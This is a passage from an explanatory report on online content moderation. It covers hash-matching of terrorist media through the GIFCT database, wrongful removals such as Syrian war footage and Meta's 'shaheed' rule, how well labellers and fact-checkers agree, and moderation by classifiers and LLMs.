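3. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.
4. Read the digits row by row, to get a string of 16 bits.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their strings differ, a number called the Hamming distance. A company chooses a cut-off, and any picture at or below that distance from a banked picture counts as a match. In the invented example below, the bank contains a still from a propaganda video, and the cut-off is 3.

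| Uploaded picture | Hash | Distance from the banked still | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The still itself, which a researcher posts unchanged | 1101 0011 1000 0110 | 0 | Yes |
| A supporter's copy, saved at lower quality | 1101 0111 1000 0100 | 2 | Yes |
| A news report's copy, with a caption along the bottom | 1101 0011 1000 1011 | 3 | Yes |
| An unrelated holiday photograph | 0101 0110 1010 1100 | 6 | No |
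| A supporter's copy, flipped left to right | 1011 1100 0001 0110 | 8 | No |

The supporter who flipped the picture has evaded the filter. Raising the cut-off to 8 would catch that copy, but it would also catch the holiday photograph. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would clear the news report because its caption changed the bottom row of the grid, but a supporter who added a slogan of the same size could evade the filter in the same way. No cut-off can clear the researcher while catching the supporters, because the researcher's file is the closest match.

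Real systems use longer strings, which makes accidental matches much less likely. Meta's PDQ, released for public use in 2019, produces 256 bits and has a suggested cut-off of 31 differing bits. Two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half their bits, or 128, which is far above the cut-off. For video, software can hash a series of frames and compare the sequences. Companies can also store hashes of flipped or cropped versions to catch copies altered in those ways.

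Matching is therefore usually correct about whether one file is a copy of another. Most of its serious mistakes happen when somebody has put the wrong file in the bank or when a user has a good reason to post genuine propaganda.

### The database that companies share

The database that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced in 2016 now belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that began in 2017 with four member companies. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. X, formerly Twitter, left that year. The report names 23 companies and services that use the database or are connecting to it, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord and Zoom.

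When a member finds a file on its own platform that it considers terrorist or violent extremist, it computes a hash of the file. If the file fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the member adds the hash to the database with labels describing the file's content. The member doesn't share the file or any data about the user who posted it. Nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash, which protects privacy but prevents other members from seeing what they are matching against unless they find a copy. GIFCT can also add hashes.

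The taxonomy has moved from relying on a list of organisations towards considering what people do. At first it covered only images and videos from organisations on a UN Security Council sanctions list, which names Al-Qaeda, ISIS and groups that the Council associates with them. After the Christchurch attack it expanded to attackers' footage of their own violence, and from 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and documents carrying an organisation's branding. Members define terrorism slightly differently, so GIFCT limits the taxonomy to severe material on which they broadly agree.

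By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and about 200 texts. That is about six hashes per item, and the ratio is far higher for some attacks. The Christchurch attack alone has 90,772 hashes, probably in large part because users re-edited the footage so often to evade the filters.

About 92% of the hashes carry a label for the kind of behaviour involved. Of those labels, 76% are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent, credible threats. So the largest category is the one that European officials find hardest to define. Many of its files may still be clear cases, since GIFCT intends the database for severe material, and an official ISIS film celebrating a massacre is glorification by anybody's standard. But the label doesn't show how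 many of the files are like that film and how many are closer to the song about the dead fighter.

Members can comment on one another's entries. About 2% of hashes had such feedback, and the vast majority of it agreed with the entry. That is somewhat reassuring, although members chose which hashes to comment on. Old entries can also be impossible to check, because each company deletes stored files after a certain period and may then have only the hash. GIFCT allows members to withdraw entries for this reason, but does not say that they must.

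### How one mistake can reach several companies

Suppose a reviewer at one company mistakes a news agency's photograph of ISIS fighters for propaganda and adds its hash to the shared database. A journalist then uploads the photograph to a second platform, which sends all matches to a reviewer, who recognises the picture as a news agency's and leaves it up. A lecturer uploads it to a third platform, which blocks matches automatically, so the upload fails although nobody at that company has seen the photograph.

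GIFCT says that adding a hash never automatically removes content from another member's platform, and its diagram shows the second company sending the match to a person. FRA, however, reports that platforms take down hash matches automatically, and one platform employee said that software stops users from uploading the same or very similar content again. These accounts are compatible because each member decides what to do with a match. A member that removes matches automatically is in effect adopting another company's judgment.

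A bad entry can last a long time even within one company, as the Colombian police cartoon did at Meta despite the successful appeals. In a shared database, one company may have the evidence of a mistake while another has the power to withdraw the entry. If the lecturer appeals and wins, the third platform may restore the photograph without telling anybody else. Some of FRA's interviewees worried about this lack of transparency and accountability for errors in shared hashes.

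### The case for matching without waiting

Despite these risks, the case for automatic matching is strong in the hours after an attack. In FRA's interviews, officials, platform employees and academics all accepted that platforms must act quickly to stop footage of attacks and terrorist manifestos from going viral, though they disagreed about whether other terrorist content is as urgent. These groups argue about most other parts of the regulation, so their agreement on footage and manifestos is good evidence that the rule there depends little on who applies it.

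There are good reasons to block copies of an attack video. An attacker who livestreams a murder is using the platform to reach an audience, and every copy helps him do so. The Christchurch video has inspired later attackers. Reporters can describe an attack without the full recording, so the public loses little from a block that lasts a few days. Matching also spares reviewers from watching the same killing again for every new upload.

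GIFCT has kept its emergency procedure fairly narrow. During 2025 its members shared information about 113 violent incidents, and GIFCT activated its response framework for 14 of them. Members began sharing hashes of footage from only two of those 14, stabbings in Finland and Russia that the attackers livestreamed. GIFCT's board must now make a formal decision before members can start sharing hashes, and the executive director also decides where needed.

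Official propaganda is also a good candidate for automatic removal. If a recruitment film carries an organisation's logo and tells viewers how to join, reviewers with very different politics should agree about it. Most people who post the whole film probably want to distribute it, and a researcher who needs to cite it can describe it or use an archive. Automatic removal will still sometimes be wrong, but a reviewer who checked each copy would also make mistakes and would take longer.

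Even so, one official told FRA that no tool was good enough to work without human analysis. "Keywords help, hashes help, but mainly it is analyst work," the official said. That is certainly true of finding and judging new material, but less obviously true of recognizing another copy of a murder video that has already been copied thousands of times.

### Evidence lost from Syria

Some experts FRA interviewed suggested replacing the glorification test with a much narrower one that covers only material to be removed whatever its context, such as footage of beheadings. A classifier or a reviewer could identify such footage with little dispute. But the footage may also be a recording of a war crime, and sometimes the best one available.

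Foreign journalists and investigators could reach few of the places in Syria where people were dying, so videos that residents and fighters posted online became an important record of the war. The Syrian Archive, which collects and verifies these videos, has repeatedly found that platforms have removed some of them. By June 2020, about 21% of the roughly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had saved were no longer on the site, according to a 2020 Human Rights Watch report on lost evidence. Human Rights Watch also checked more than 5,000 social media posts cited in its own work and found that about 11% were gone.

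These figures don't measure filter errors, because users delete their own videos, reviewers remove some by hand, and many of the clips broke the platforms' rules on violence. YouTube's large removals of Syrian videos in 2017 also followed the introduction of new machine-learning software, not copy-matching alone. But matching can make such a loss permanent. If the hash of a removed video is added to a bank, the filter will block a witness who saved the video from posting it again.

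These collections contain only videos that somebody saved. Nobody can count those that a filter stopped before an archivist saw them. Earlier takedowns are better for preventing harm, but they make it harder to find out what was lost.

Such footage can be evidence in court even when perpetrators made it as propaganda. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied largely on videos of executions. A platform could reasonably have removed those videos from public view, but a filter's classification of a video as showing terrorism does not justify destroying it.

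Platforms can avoid much of this harm by hiding a file from the public instead of deleting it. The EU regulation requires them to keep material removed under an order for six months, in case of legal proceedings. But most removals happen under companies' own rules, and the requirement doesn't cover all of those. War-crimes investigations also commonly begin years later. Human Rights Watch proposed that companies hand over such material to an independent archive. But an archive wouldn't help a resident who wanted to tell the public about a massacre that week. For that, the platform has to leave some violent footage up, perhaps behind a warning, and someone has to decide which footage to leave up.

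### The word "shaheed"

Platforms also match words, which, like files, can be used for different purposes. Meta keeps a list of dangerous organisations and individuals, and for years it treated the Arabic word "shaheed" as praise whenever a user applied it to somebody on the list. The word is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents, in the line of duty or as victims of crime, and in some reports it is simply a respectful way to say that somebody has been killed.

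Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals under its rules than any other word or phrase. In a March 2024 advisory opinion, the Board concluded that the policy was too broad and restricted free expression disproportionately. It advised Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a further sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated as terrorist. Meta agreed later that year to change the policy.

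The old rule, like a ban on every image of an ISIS flag, was easy to apply consistently because reviewers and filters only had to recognise a name and a word. But it was based on the false assumption that "shaheed" always expresses approval. The Board's version requires more judgment, and it will still catch some reporting because news photographs of dead fighters often show weapons. However, it makes the filter look for evidence of what the writer meant.

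### Muslims, Arabic speakers and the far right

The shaheed policy affected users of one language far more than others, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that this was part of a wider pattern. Between July 2024 and January 2025, its staff interviewed 62 people from platforms, civil-society groups, universities and the authorities that apply the EU regulation, for about 90 minutes each on average. FRA promised everyone anonymity, which probably helped people speak frankly about counterterrorism work but also means that readers can't check who said what. Few platforms agreed to take part, and FRA does not claim that the findings represent the whole EU.

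The agency concluded that Muslims and Arabic speakers are at higher risk of having legitimate posts removed. Interviewees gave several reasons. The same term can mean different things in different Arabic dialects, translation tools are of limited use with these dialects, and filters are less accurate on some of them. Users who live in or write about places where listed organisations are active, such as Afghan and Syrian refugees, also have to mention those organisations more often than other people. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza that followed, several interviewees saw a rise in removal orders, which mostly concerned pro-Palestinian content.

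Far-right material gets less attention than jihadist material. Europol, the EU's police agency, runs the system through which national authorities send removal orders. About 84% of the orders between July 2023 and March 2025 targeted jihadist content and about 13% targeted right-wing content, according to Europol figures reported by FRA. About half of the officials with experience of issuing orders said that they dealt mainly or only with jihadist material. A few believed that the regulation did not apply to other kinds, although its definition doesn't distinguish between kinds.

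An 84% share does not by itself prove bias. Europe's security services regard jihadism as a major threat, and the share would be appropriate if jihadists produced 84% of the terrorist content in circulation, but nobody has a reliable count. Removal orders are also a small and unusual sample. Authorities send far more referrals, but don't publish comparable figures on what those target.

Two other findings suggest that the imbalance doesn't simply reflect differences in threat. The lists that officials and platforms rely on include very few far-right groups, so far-right material usually lacks the link to a listed group that makes a case easy to decide. And when Tech Against Terrorism flagged content to platforms, they removed a smaller percentage of the right-wing material than of the jihadist material, according to data cited by FRA. That comparison is more informative than the share of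 orders because Tech Against Terrorism had already found both kinds of material and judged them to be terrorist. The gap could still partly reflect differences in how clearly the posts broke each platform's rules.

More than half of the officials told FRA that non-jihadist content was harder to assess. Right-wing extremists often use jokes, memes and jargon, belong to no formal organisation, and know roughly where the legal limits are. An official who sticks to clear cases will therefore find more of them among jihadist posts. This caution protects free speech in each decision, but it can also make jihadist posts a disproportionate share of the content officials act on.

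The evidence on wrongful removals is weaker than the evidence on the far right because it rests mostly on experts' observations rather than a count of mistakes. Platforms' transparency reports could supply such a count, but they generally don't break removals down by language or region. Some interviewees also described people in migrant communities who alter their spelling or avoid certain subjects for fear of losing their accounts. FRA accepts that this effect is hard to measure. If it is common, even a perfect count of wrongly deleted posts would understate the lost speech, because it would leave out posts that people decided not to write.

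Adding more far-right groups to the lists would reduce the imbalance where such groups exist and brand their material. It would do little about an anonymous meme. A company could add the meme to its hash bank, but the filter would then catch everyone who posted it, including people mocking it or warning others what it meant.

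## Labelling examples and measuring whether judges agree

Copy-matching needs only one human decision per file, but a classifier needs many labelled examples. Companies also test the classifier on such examples, so its precision and recall measure how well it agrees with the labellers. If the labellers disagree with one another, a good score is weaker evidence that the classifier's decisions are correct.

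*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI labelled examples for a filter that detects hateful, violent, sexual and other undesired text. When the instructions were vague, labellers relied on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels interfered with the model's training. OpenAI responded with more detailed definitions and regular meetings about borderline cases. To find mistakes, it split its training examples in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Staff checked a sample of the examples where model and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of that sample was mislabelled, people relabelled all the disputed examples.

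This kind of auditing catches carelessness and misunderstood instructions. But OpenAI treated its own auditors' answers as correct, so the method has the same weakness as Meta's comparisons with its most experienced reviewers.

### Why 90% agreement can be a poor result

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of posts two judges label the same way, but like accuracy, it is misleading when one label is rare. Only 0.017% of a sample of prompts people typed into OpenAI's models contained hateful threats. Two labellers who marked every prompt as harmless without reading it would agree 100% of the time. Markov and colleagues avoided this problem by auditing mainly the examples that a labeller or the model had marked as harmful.

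Another solution is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In an invented example, two judges each mark 10 of 100 posts as false and agree on 90 of the 100.

| | Judge B: false | Judge B: not false | Total |
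|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: false | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Judge A: not false | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If each judge had picked 10 posts at random, both would have marked a given post as false 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and as not false 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each judge had marked 50 posts as false and still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

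Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", though these cut-offs are only conventions. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to three or more judges, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also allows for missing answers.

Suppose a filter learns to copy Judge A perfectly. A company that tested it on A's labels would find no errors. Testing it on Judge B's labels would show an accuracy of 90% but a precision and a recall of only 50% each, because B agrees with only 5 of the filter's 10 flags and the filter misses 5 items that B flagged. Better software could not match both judges' labels, because the judges disagree about the right answers.

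### How often fact-checkers agree

Uscinski and Amazeen's dispute over fact-checking was partly about how much agreement among fact-checkers proves. It is also unclear how much fact-checkers agree. Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only one in ten statements had a verdict from both. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the range of "half true" or "mostly false". The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a kappa of 0.52 and described that as much lower than social scientists would accept in their own coding.

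Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found far more agreement. They collected 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact had published since 2016 and used software to find claims that both had checked. Of 749 matched claims, 521 (70%) had identical ratings. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why. In 98 cases, the ratings differed because the scales did; Snopes has labels such as "Scam" and "Miscaptioned" that PolitiFact lacks. In 57 cases, the claims were similar but not the same. In another 59, the two organisations had focused on different parts of a claim, and a few ratings differed because the checks were done at different times. After accounting for these differences, Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction.

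Treating differences of focus as superficial may discount too much disagreement. One of the 59 cases concerned a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes and PolitiFact both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009, but Snopes rated the claim "false" and PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because the budget for lawmakers' offices had gone up. That difference is trivial, but half-truths are hard to judge in large part because judges must decide which part of a claim matters most. A filter's designers would want to know when judges disagree about that.

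Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared PolitiFact and the Post again, this time on statements that Donald Trump made as president. Where both had graded how deceptive a statement was, their grades had a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The two nevertheless agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false or misleading at all. For example, when Trump said that he had won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave the claim four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers", while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State. Markowitz and colleagues could reasonably count this as agreement, since both organisations found something wrong with the claim. But a platform that deletes false posts and leaves up half-true ones would have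 to choose between the two verdicts.

Fact-checkers also choose what to check (PolitiFact skips statements with no verifiable fact), whereas a filter has to score whatever people post. *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) comes closer to the filter's situation. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners collected posts about subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. They sampled 500 posts per platform per country, covering six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and gave widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection. In each country, a junior fact-checker labelled all the posts, and a senior one labelled a random fifth without seeing the junior's answers.

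The two checkers chose the same label for 87.5% of the posts from March and April 2025. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports 85% agreement for posts from October 2025. Many of the disagreements were about whether a post was credible or merely unverifiable, which would make no difference to a filter that leaves both kinds up. Disagreements about whether a post was abusive could matter more. In the first round, the junior checker in Slovakia labelled 66 posts as abusive, and 57 kept that label after the two checkers discussed their disagreements. In October, 56 of 68 kept it. Most of the rest became "unverifiable" or "borderline" (misleading but not clearly false).

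Amarasinghe and colleagues used the changes from the first round to estimate the results if a senior fact-checker had reviewed every post. The estimated share of misinformation in the French posts rose from 17.5% to 19.7%, so the junior checker there probably missed misinformation more often than they wrongly flagged other posts. On Facebook in France, the share rose from 16% to 21%. The Spanish figure stayed at 5%.

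Counting borderline posts as misleading changed the results more than these corrections did. In the first round, misinformation made up about 20% of the TikTok posts and 13% of the Facebook posts when Science Feedback left borderline posts out of the calculation. Including them raised the figures to 32% and 25%. Two fact-checkers could label every post identically and still report very different amounts of misinformation if only one counted the borderline posts.

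Agreement was lowest in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). The researchers hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers to research 207 articles and rate each one "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell". Facebook's systems had selected the articles using signals such as a high predicted chance of being false or misleading. All three fact-checkers gave the same answer for 49% of the articles, and each gave a different answer for 9%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. The researchers had discussed disagreements with the fact-checkers after a trial round and found that these were reasoned differences of opinion rather than sloppy work.

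| Study | What the judges rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had chosen to check | 70% had the same rating; one real contradiction in 749 |
| Markowitz and colleagues | Trump's statements, as graded by PolitiFact and the Post | Correlation of 0.45 on degree; near-complete on whether a statement was false or misleading |
| Science Feedback | A random sample of widely viewed posts on disputed subjects | 87.5% had the same label |
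| Allen and colleagues | Articles that Facebook's systems had selected | All three judges agreed on 49%; kappa 0.38 |

Three differences help reconcile these results. Organisations that choose their own claims tend to choose ones they can settle, whereas Facebook's systems searched for doubtful articles. A six-grade scale also gives judges more ways to differ than a choice between true and false. Finally, organisations checking the same claim have already reduced it to a sentence, whereas someone labelling a whole post or article has to decide what it claims before deciding whether the claim is true.

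A filter is trained on whole posts, so the last two rows are the better guide to the quality of its labels. They differ partly because Science Feedback's percentage doesn't correct for chance agreement and its sample probably contained more easy cases. The articles that Facebook selected resemble the posts that would be hardest for a filter to classify, and one fact-checker's verdict is an unreliable standard for them. Allen and colleagues warn against treating a single fact-checker's ratings as the truth when training a model, which they say researchers often do.

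### Politics, identity and offence

None of this addresses Uscinski's objection that fact-checkers may agree because they share the same politics. The researchers did not set out to compare fact-checkers from opposing political camps. Others have made such comparisons with ordinary labellers, but mostly for offensive or toxic language. Whether a comment is offensive depends partly on who is reading it, so two people can disagree without either being mistaken, whereas the answer to a factual question, such as whether a vaccine contains a microchip, is the same for everyone.

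In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that labellers' identities and beliefs were strongly associated with what they rated as toxic. Labellers who were more conservative, or who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A company that recruited labellers without asking about their views could unknowingly build this pattern into its filter.

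Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, studied comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Their pilot drew twice as many Democrats as Republicans and independents combined, so in the main study they required at least six labellers from each group per comment. Democrats and independents agreed most, with a kappa of 0.43, almost the same as in the invented example above. The labellers also had to predict what people with other politics would find offensive, and Republicans were the worst at this. A company therefore can't safely ask one group to answer for another.

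The same researchers ran nine offensive-speech filters on three million comments. Fleiss' kappa among the filters was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the news channel. All nine filters flagged only 0.03% of the comments. About 17.5% were flagged by exactly one filter, so the choice of filter decided whether those comments were flagged. Eight of the nine filters used the same type of model, but the researchers had trained each on a different collection of labelled posts. Most of the disagreement among those eight therefore probably came from the examples and labels rather than the software's design.

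Politics does not appear to be the main cause of disagreement about offence. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the human labels and found that people disagreed almost as much with their own side as with everyone else. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 among Democrats, 0.14 among Republicans and 0.21 among independents, compared with 0.15, 0.15 and 0.18 between each group and everyone else. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since the labellers were online workers earning ten cents a comment. But balancing a team politically would not be enough to make its members agree.

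These findings probably apply best to rules about how a post comes across, such as a ban on glorifying terrorism. They are much weaker evidence about whether people with different politics can recognise a false claim.

### Balanced crowds and fact-checkers

Allen and colleagues compared their three fact-checkers with 1,128 Americans recruited online. Each participant rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, which took about 36 seconds per article. The fact-checkers had spent up to half an hour on each article. The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

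Individual participants were often wrong, but averaging their ratings partly cancelled out their errors. When participants could see an article's publisher, the average rating of a balanced group of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the publisher's name, it took a group of 12 to do as well. A group of ten cost about 90 cents per article.

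The comparison favours the crowd somewhat. Allen and colleagues compared the group with the average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any one fact-checker's opinion. The figure of 0.62, however, compares individual fact-checkers with each other. If the three were equally reliable, a group of eight would have a correlation of roughly 0.50 with any one of them, and a group of 22 would reach about 0.57. These figures are still impressive for people who hadn't opened the article, but they suggest that the crowd came close to a fact-checker's performance without matching it.

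Larger groups could also separate true articles from the rest reasonably well. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers had rated true and one that they hadn't, a group of 26 gave the true one the higher rating 86% of the time. The figure rose to at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and fell to between 74% and 78% for the others, which suggests that some articles were hard to classify by any method.

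The result also bears on Uscinski's objection. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, as he would expect if fact-checkers leaned left, but this would also happen if Republicans in this sample were less accurate. The balanced groups, which were half Republican, still came close to the fact-checkers' verdicts, and removing the Republicans brought no significant improvement. Shared liberal politics is therefore unlikely to explain most of the verdicts. Bias could have more influence on the verdicts for political articles, because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less on those (a correlation of 0.56) than on other articles (0.69).

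William Godel and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *Moderating with the Mob* (2021). They asked ordinary people and professional fact-checkers to evaluate 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple ways of combining the public's answers nor machine-learning models built on them performed as well as the professionals. Both methods worked best when they used only answers from people who knew a lot about politics, a group that does not represent the public as a whole.

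Timing may explain part of the difference. A story less than three days old may have no published fact-check, and readers have had little chance to hear that it is wrong. Allen and colleagues cautioned that both crowds and fact-checkers might perform differently when facts are changing quickly. They also could not inspect how Facebook chose the articles. The studies support using a crowd to decide which articles deserve attention, but Godel's results are a good reason not to let it replace fact-checkers on breaking news.

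Allen and colleagues assigned articles to participants at random, which makes it hard for an organised group to swing a rating. Such a group could do so more easily when volunteers choose what to rate, as they do for community notes. A politically balanced crowd is easiest to assemble in a country with two parties of similar size. Elsewhere, averaging the ratings could let a majority rate a falsehood about a minority as true.

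### What a majority vote hides

Most training sets allow only one label per post, so several people's answers are usually combined by majority vote. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026) asked four people to sort 958 claims about climate change into 27 types of denial, such as doubting that humans are the cause, or to mark them as free of disinformation. All four agreed on 67% of the claims. Three agreed on another 17%, and their answer became the label. Two of the researchers settled the remaining 17%.

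The finished labels don't show which were unanimous and which two people settled in discussion, so a model trained on them learns from both kinds in the same way.

The same project shows how a common label can inflate an overall agreement score. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.785 across all the labels, but 71.5% of the claims contained no disinformation, and those were easier to agree on. Alpha averaged 0.651 for the types of denial themselves, just under the 0.667 that researchers often treat as the minimum. It rose to 0.697 when Abu Ahmad and colleagues merged the types into five broad groups.

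Voting can also make opposing groups seem to agree more than they do. Pandita and colleagues compared each political group's most popular answer about a comment with the most popular answer among everybody else. Alpha was then between 0.32 and 0.49, two or three times as high as when they compared individuals. The comments and the people were the same, but using only the most popular answers left out the minority within each group.

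Disagreement among labellers affects a filter's test scores. Suppose five people label each post and always split three to two. A filter that always predicts the majority's answer would score 100% against the majority labels, but two of the five people would disagree with it on every post, so it would match individual labels only 60% of the time. No filter that gives one verdict per post could match more of them.

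Mitchell Gordon and colleagues applied this reasoning to real data in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021). They first estimated how often labellers would contradict themselves if they saw the same post again, so as not to count slips as opinions. They then compared each prediction with the individual labellers' stable opinions instead of the majority's. On one task, detecting toxic comments, the same classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The lower score is a better guide to how many people would object to the classifier's decisions, because the higher one measured how well it predicted the winning side of a vote.

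Some researchers therefore recommend keeping every labeller's answer. A model can then learn to predict that, say, 60% of people would call a post misleading, rather than just that the post is misleading. A platform could act automatically on posts where nearly everybody would agree and send the contested ones to a reviewer. Allen and colleagues suggest a similar use of crowd ratings, in which platforms reduce how many people see an article in proportion to its score instead of classifying it as true or false.

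Keeping the spread of labellers' answers costs more, because each post needs several labellers, and the result still depends on whom the company recruits. It also suits questions about offensiveness better than questions of fact. How offensive a joke is depends mostly on how many people find it offensive, so a figure such as 60% is informative. But if 40% of the labellers believe that a vaccine contains microchips, a filter that preserves their answers will treat the claim as contested, despite long-standing evidence that it is false.

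## Classifying new posts by machine

When a post matches nothing in a hash bank, a platform can judge it with a classifier trained on labelled posts or an LLM that reads the written policy. Both methods work mainly from the post itself, which is often enough to tell that the writer is discussing vaccines or is angry, but rarely enough to tell whether the post is true.

### Learning from labelled examples

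A classifier turns a post into numbers and combines them into a score. One of the simplest kinds gives each word or phrase a weight, and learns the weights like this:

1. Engineers collect posts that people have labelled as breaking the rule or not, and set some aside for testing.
2. For each remaining post, the program adds up the weights of its words and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
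3. It compares the score with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer together.
4. It goes through all the posts many times, until the scores stop improving.
5. Engineers test the finished classifier on the posts they set aside.

Classifiers usually convert the total to a score with the formula score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)), which turns a total of 0 into a score of 0.5. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a classifier for praise of terrorists starts every post at −3 and has learned weights of +2.5 for "martyr", +2 for "glory" and −2 for "police said".

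| Post | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Glory to the martyr" | −3 + 2 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "Police said the group had called the bomber a martyr" | −3 − 2 + 2.5 = −2.5 | 0.08 |
| "Police said he was a coward, but he is a martyr" | −3 − 2 + 2.5 = −2.5 | 0.08 |

The classifier correctly clears the news report in the second row but misses the praise in the third because the two posts contain the same key words. Modern classifiers use neural networks that account for word order and context, so they can learn to separate such posts if the training data includes enough of them. People who want to evade a filter change their wording or spelling, so it may work less well against them than it does in tests on ordinary posts.

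Even the best network learns the rule that its labellers applied. If they had followed Meta's old policy on the word "shaheed", the classifier would have learned to treat the word as praise whenever it appeared beside a listed name. Changing the policy would not change the classifier. A new rule can require new labelled data or further training, as Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*.

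### Giving a model the written policy

An LLM can follow instructions it has never seen before, so a platform can send it the policy along with each post. For "shaheed", a policy based on the Oversight Board's advice might read:

- Flag a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" if it also shows a weapon, states an intent to use one, or refers to a listed attack.
- Do not flag news reports or posts that condemn the person.
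- If the post does not contain enough information to decide, answer "unsure".

The platform gives the model the two lists, the post and any useful context, such as the message the post replies to. The model returns a verdict and a short reason, and another program uses the verdict to decide what happens to the post. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) is an open model built for this work, which companies can download and run themselves. Meta's older Llama Guard works similarly, with a list of unsafe categories in its instructions.

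The main improvement is that the company can change the rule by editing a paragraph. Before adopting new wording, it can run the old and new versions on the same thousand posts and see which verdicts change. The model can also use context that a simple classifier ignores and handle languages for which the company has few labelled examples. A stated reason helps a reviewer find the part of the rule that the model applied, although the reason may not be what produced the verdict. But an LLM usually costs more per post than a simple classifier, so a platform may prefer to run the classifier first and send only the doubtful posts to the LLM.

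A policy can also include past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla tested two systems, Jev and Laya, that take written instructions and return a choice or a probability instead of free text. In some tests, the systems also received the five most similar earlier posts and the decisions on them. In the results, from October 2026, these earlier cases generally helped Jev distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones and choose the right rule. They often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several of the tests, and its confidence scores were sometimes good enough to help decide which posts a person should check.

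The policy's author still has to make the hard decisions. The "shaheed" policy above exempts news reports, for example, but its author must decide whether that includes an account that posts battlefield footage every day with neutral captions and never mentions the other side. If the policy doesn't settle this, the model will usually classify the posts anyway, based on whatever concept of a news report it learned in training.

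### How much the choice of model matters

Models differ in what they learn. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems that can detect hate speech. Two were dedicated filters from OpenAI and Mistral, four were general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and one was Google's Perspective, a widely used moderation tool.

The researchers built 1.3 million sentences, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, and a hateful phrase. Some also contained a weak or strong call to act against the group. The groups ranged from races and religions to occupations and people with particular interests. Researchers can swap one part of a sentence, such as the group, and see how much each system's score changes.

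The systems disagreed widely. PsyPost reported that Mistral's filter and general model gave the highest average scores, in contrast to GPT-4o and Perspective. The researchers said that "what one flags as harmful, another might deem acceptable". They attribute the gap to the models' differing definitions of unacceptable speech, beyond technical differences in design or training.

Newer models have since replaced most of these systems. The test also used a million isolated sentences built from a template, while real posts appear in conversations, which might make the systems agree more or less often. But since the test sentences contained no jokes or context, missing either one cannot explain the disagreement. A platform that switched suppliers could therefore change which insults it tolerates without changing its public rules. *xList-Hate* (2026), which reviews similar comparisons, concludes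 that prompted models do not share a single, stable notion of hate speech.

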